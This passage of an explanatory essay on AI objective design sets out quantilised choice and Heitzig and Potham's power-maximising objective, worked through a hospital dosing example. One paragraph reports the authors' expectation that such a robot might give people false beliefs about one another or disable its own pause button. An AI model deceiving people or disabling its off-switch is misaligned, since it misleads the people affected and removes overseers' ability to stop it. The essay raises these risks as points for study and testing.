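A program also doesn't have to choose the plan with the highest score. Eckersley mentions quantilised choice, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. In its simplest form, the program takes the plans that doctors would ordinarily consider, ranks them by score and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth.

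In the earlier example, where one plan in a thousand was faulty, only about 1 per cent of the plans in the top tenth would be faulty, however many plans the program searched. But the program gives up some relief by choosing this way. If real relief typically varies by 1 point, a plan picked from the top tenth would provide about 1.7 points more than the average plan, while the best sound plan out of 10,000 would provide about 3.9 more.

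The program still needs k to rank the plans. A small error in k may matter less, because a plan only has to rank in the top tenth, but a large error could put the wrong plans in that group. If the only choice is between Ana and Ben, picking from the top half is the same as maximising, and picking from the whole list is a lottery.

### Maximising people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace welfare with people's ability to achieve whatever they might want. Their system doesn't try to learn anyone's actual goals. For each person h and each possible goal g, it estimates Vₕ(g), the probability that h would achieve g if h pursued it, allowing for h's mistakes and limited information. It then calculates

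Xₕ = Σ_g Vₕ(g)^ζ and Wₕ = log₂ Xₕ

W is the person's power in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If ζ is 2, someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1, which is 0 bits. Setting ζ above 1 therefore gives more weight to reliable options.

The system combines people with

U = −(Σₕ Xₕ^(−ξ))^η

and adds up U over time, giving less weight to later moments. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, which protects the last choice a person has. If two people each have 1 bit, the sum inside the brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. Reducing one of them to 0 bits raises that person's term to 1, so no increase in the other's power can make up for it. Setting η slightly above 1 discourages large swings in power over time.

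The system also limits how strongly it optimises by choosing each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's expected long-term score, which is always negative. With β at 5, an action scoring −1 is 32 times as likely as one scoring −2, but only 1.6 times as likely as one scoring −1.1.

In a test with one simulated person trapped behind a locked door, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but with only one person, the test can't show how the system would trade one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham also expect some unwanted behaviour. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another, or disable its own pause button if its model implied that the robot was very helpful. They call for independent testing.

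On the ward, this objective would discourage sedating Ana for long or ending her life, because either would leave her able to achieve almost nothing. But it counts pain only to the extent that it limits what people can do. A patient in agony who could still reach nearly all of her goals would get low priority for the dose, since freedom from pain would be only one possible goal among many.

Heitzig and Potham say that using probabilities between 0 and 1 avoids problems of interpersonal comparison such as utility monsters. Like the zero-one rule, this stops anyone from dominating, but it assumes that achieving a goal for certain counts the same for every person and every goal. The result depends on how finely the designer divides each person's goals. Suppose the dose would double the number of things its recipient can reliably do, from 4 to 8 for Ana or from 8 to 16 for Ben. If Ana gets it,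 the sum in the formula is ⅛ + ⅛ = 0.25, and if Ben gets it, the sum is ¼ + 1/16 = 0.31. The lower sum is better, so Ana gets the dose. If the designer lists Ana's goals in twice as much detail, her numbers become 8 and 16, and the two patients tie.
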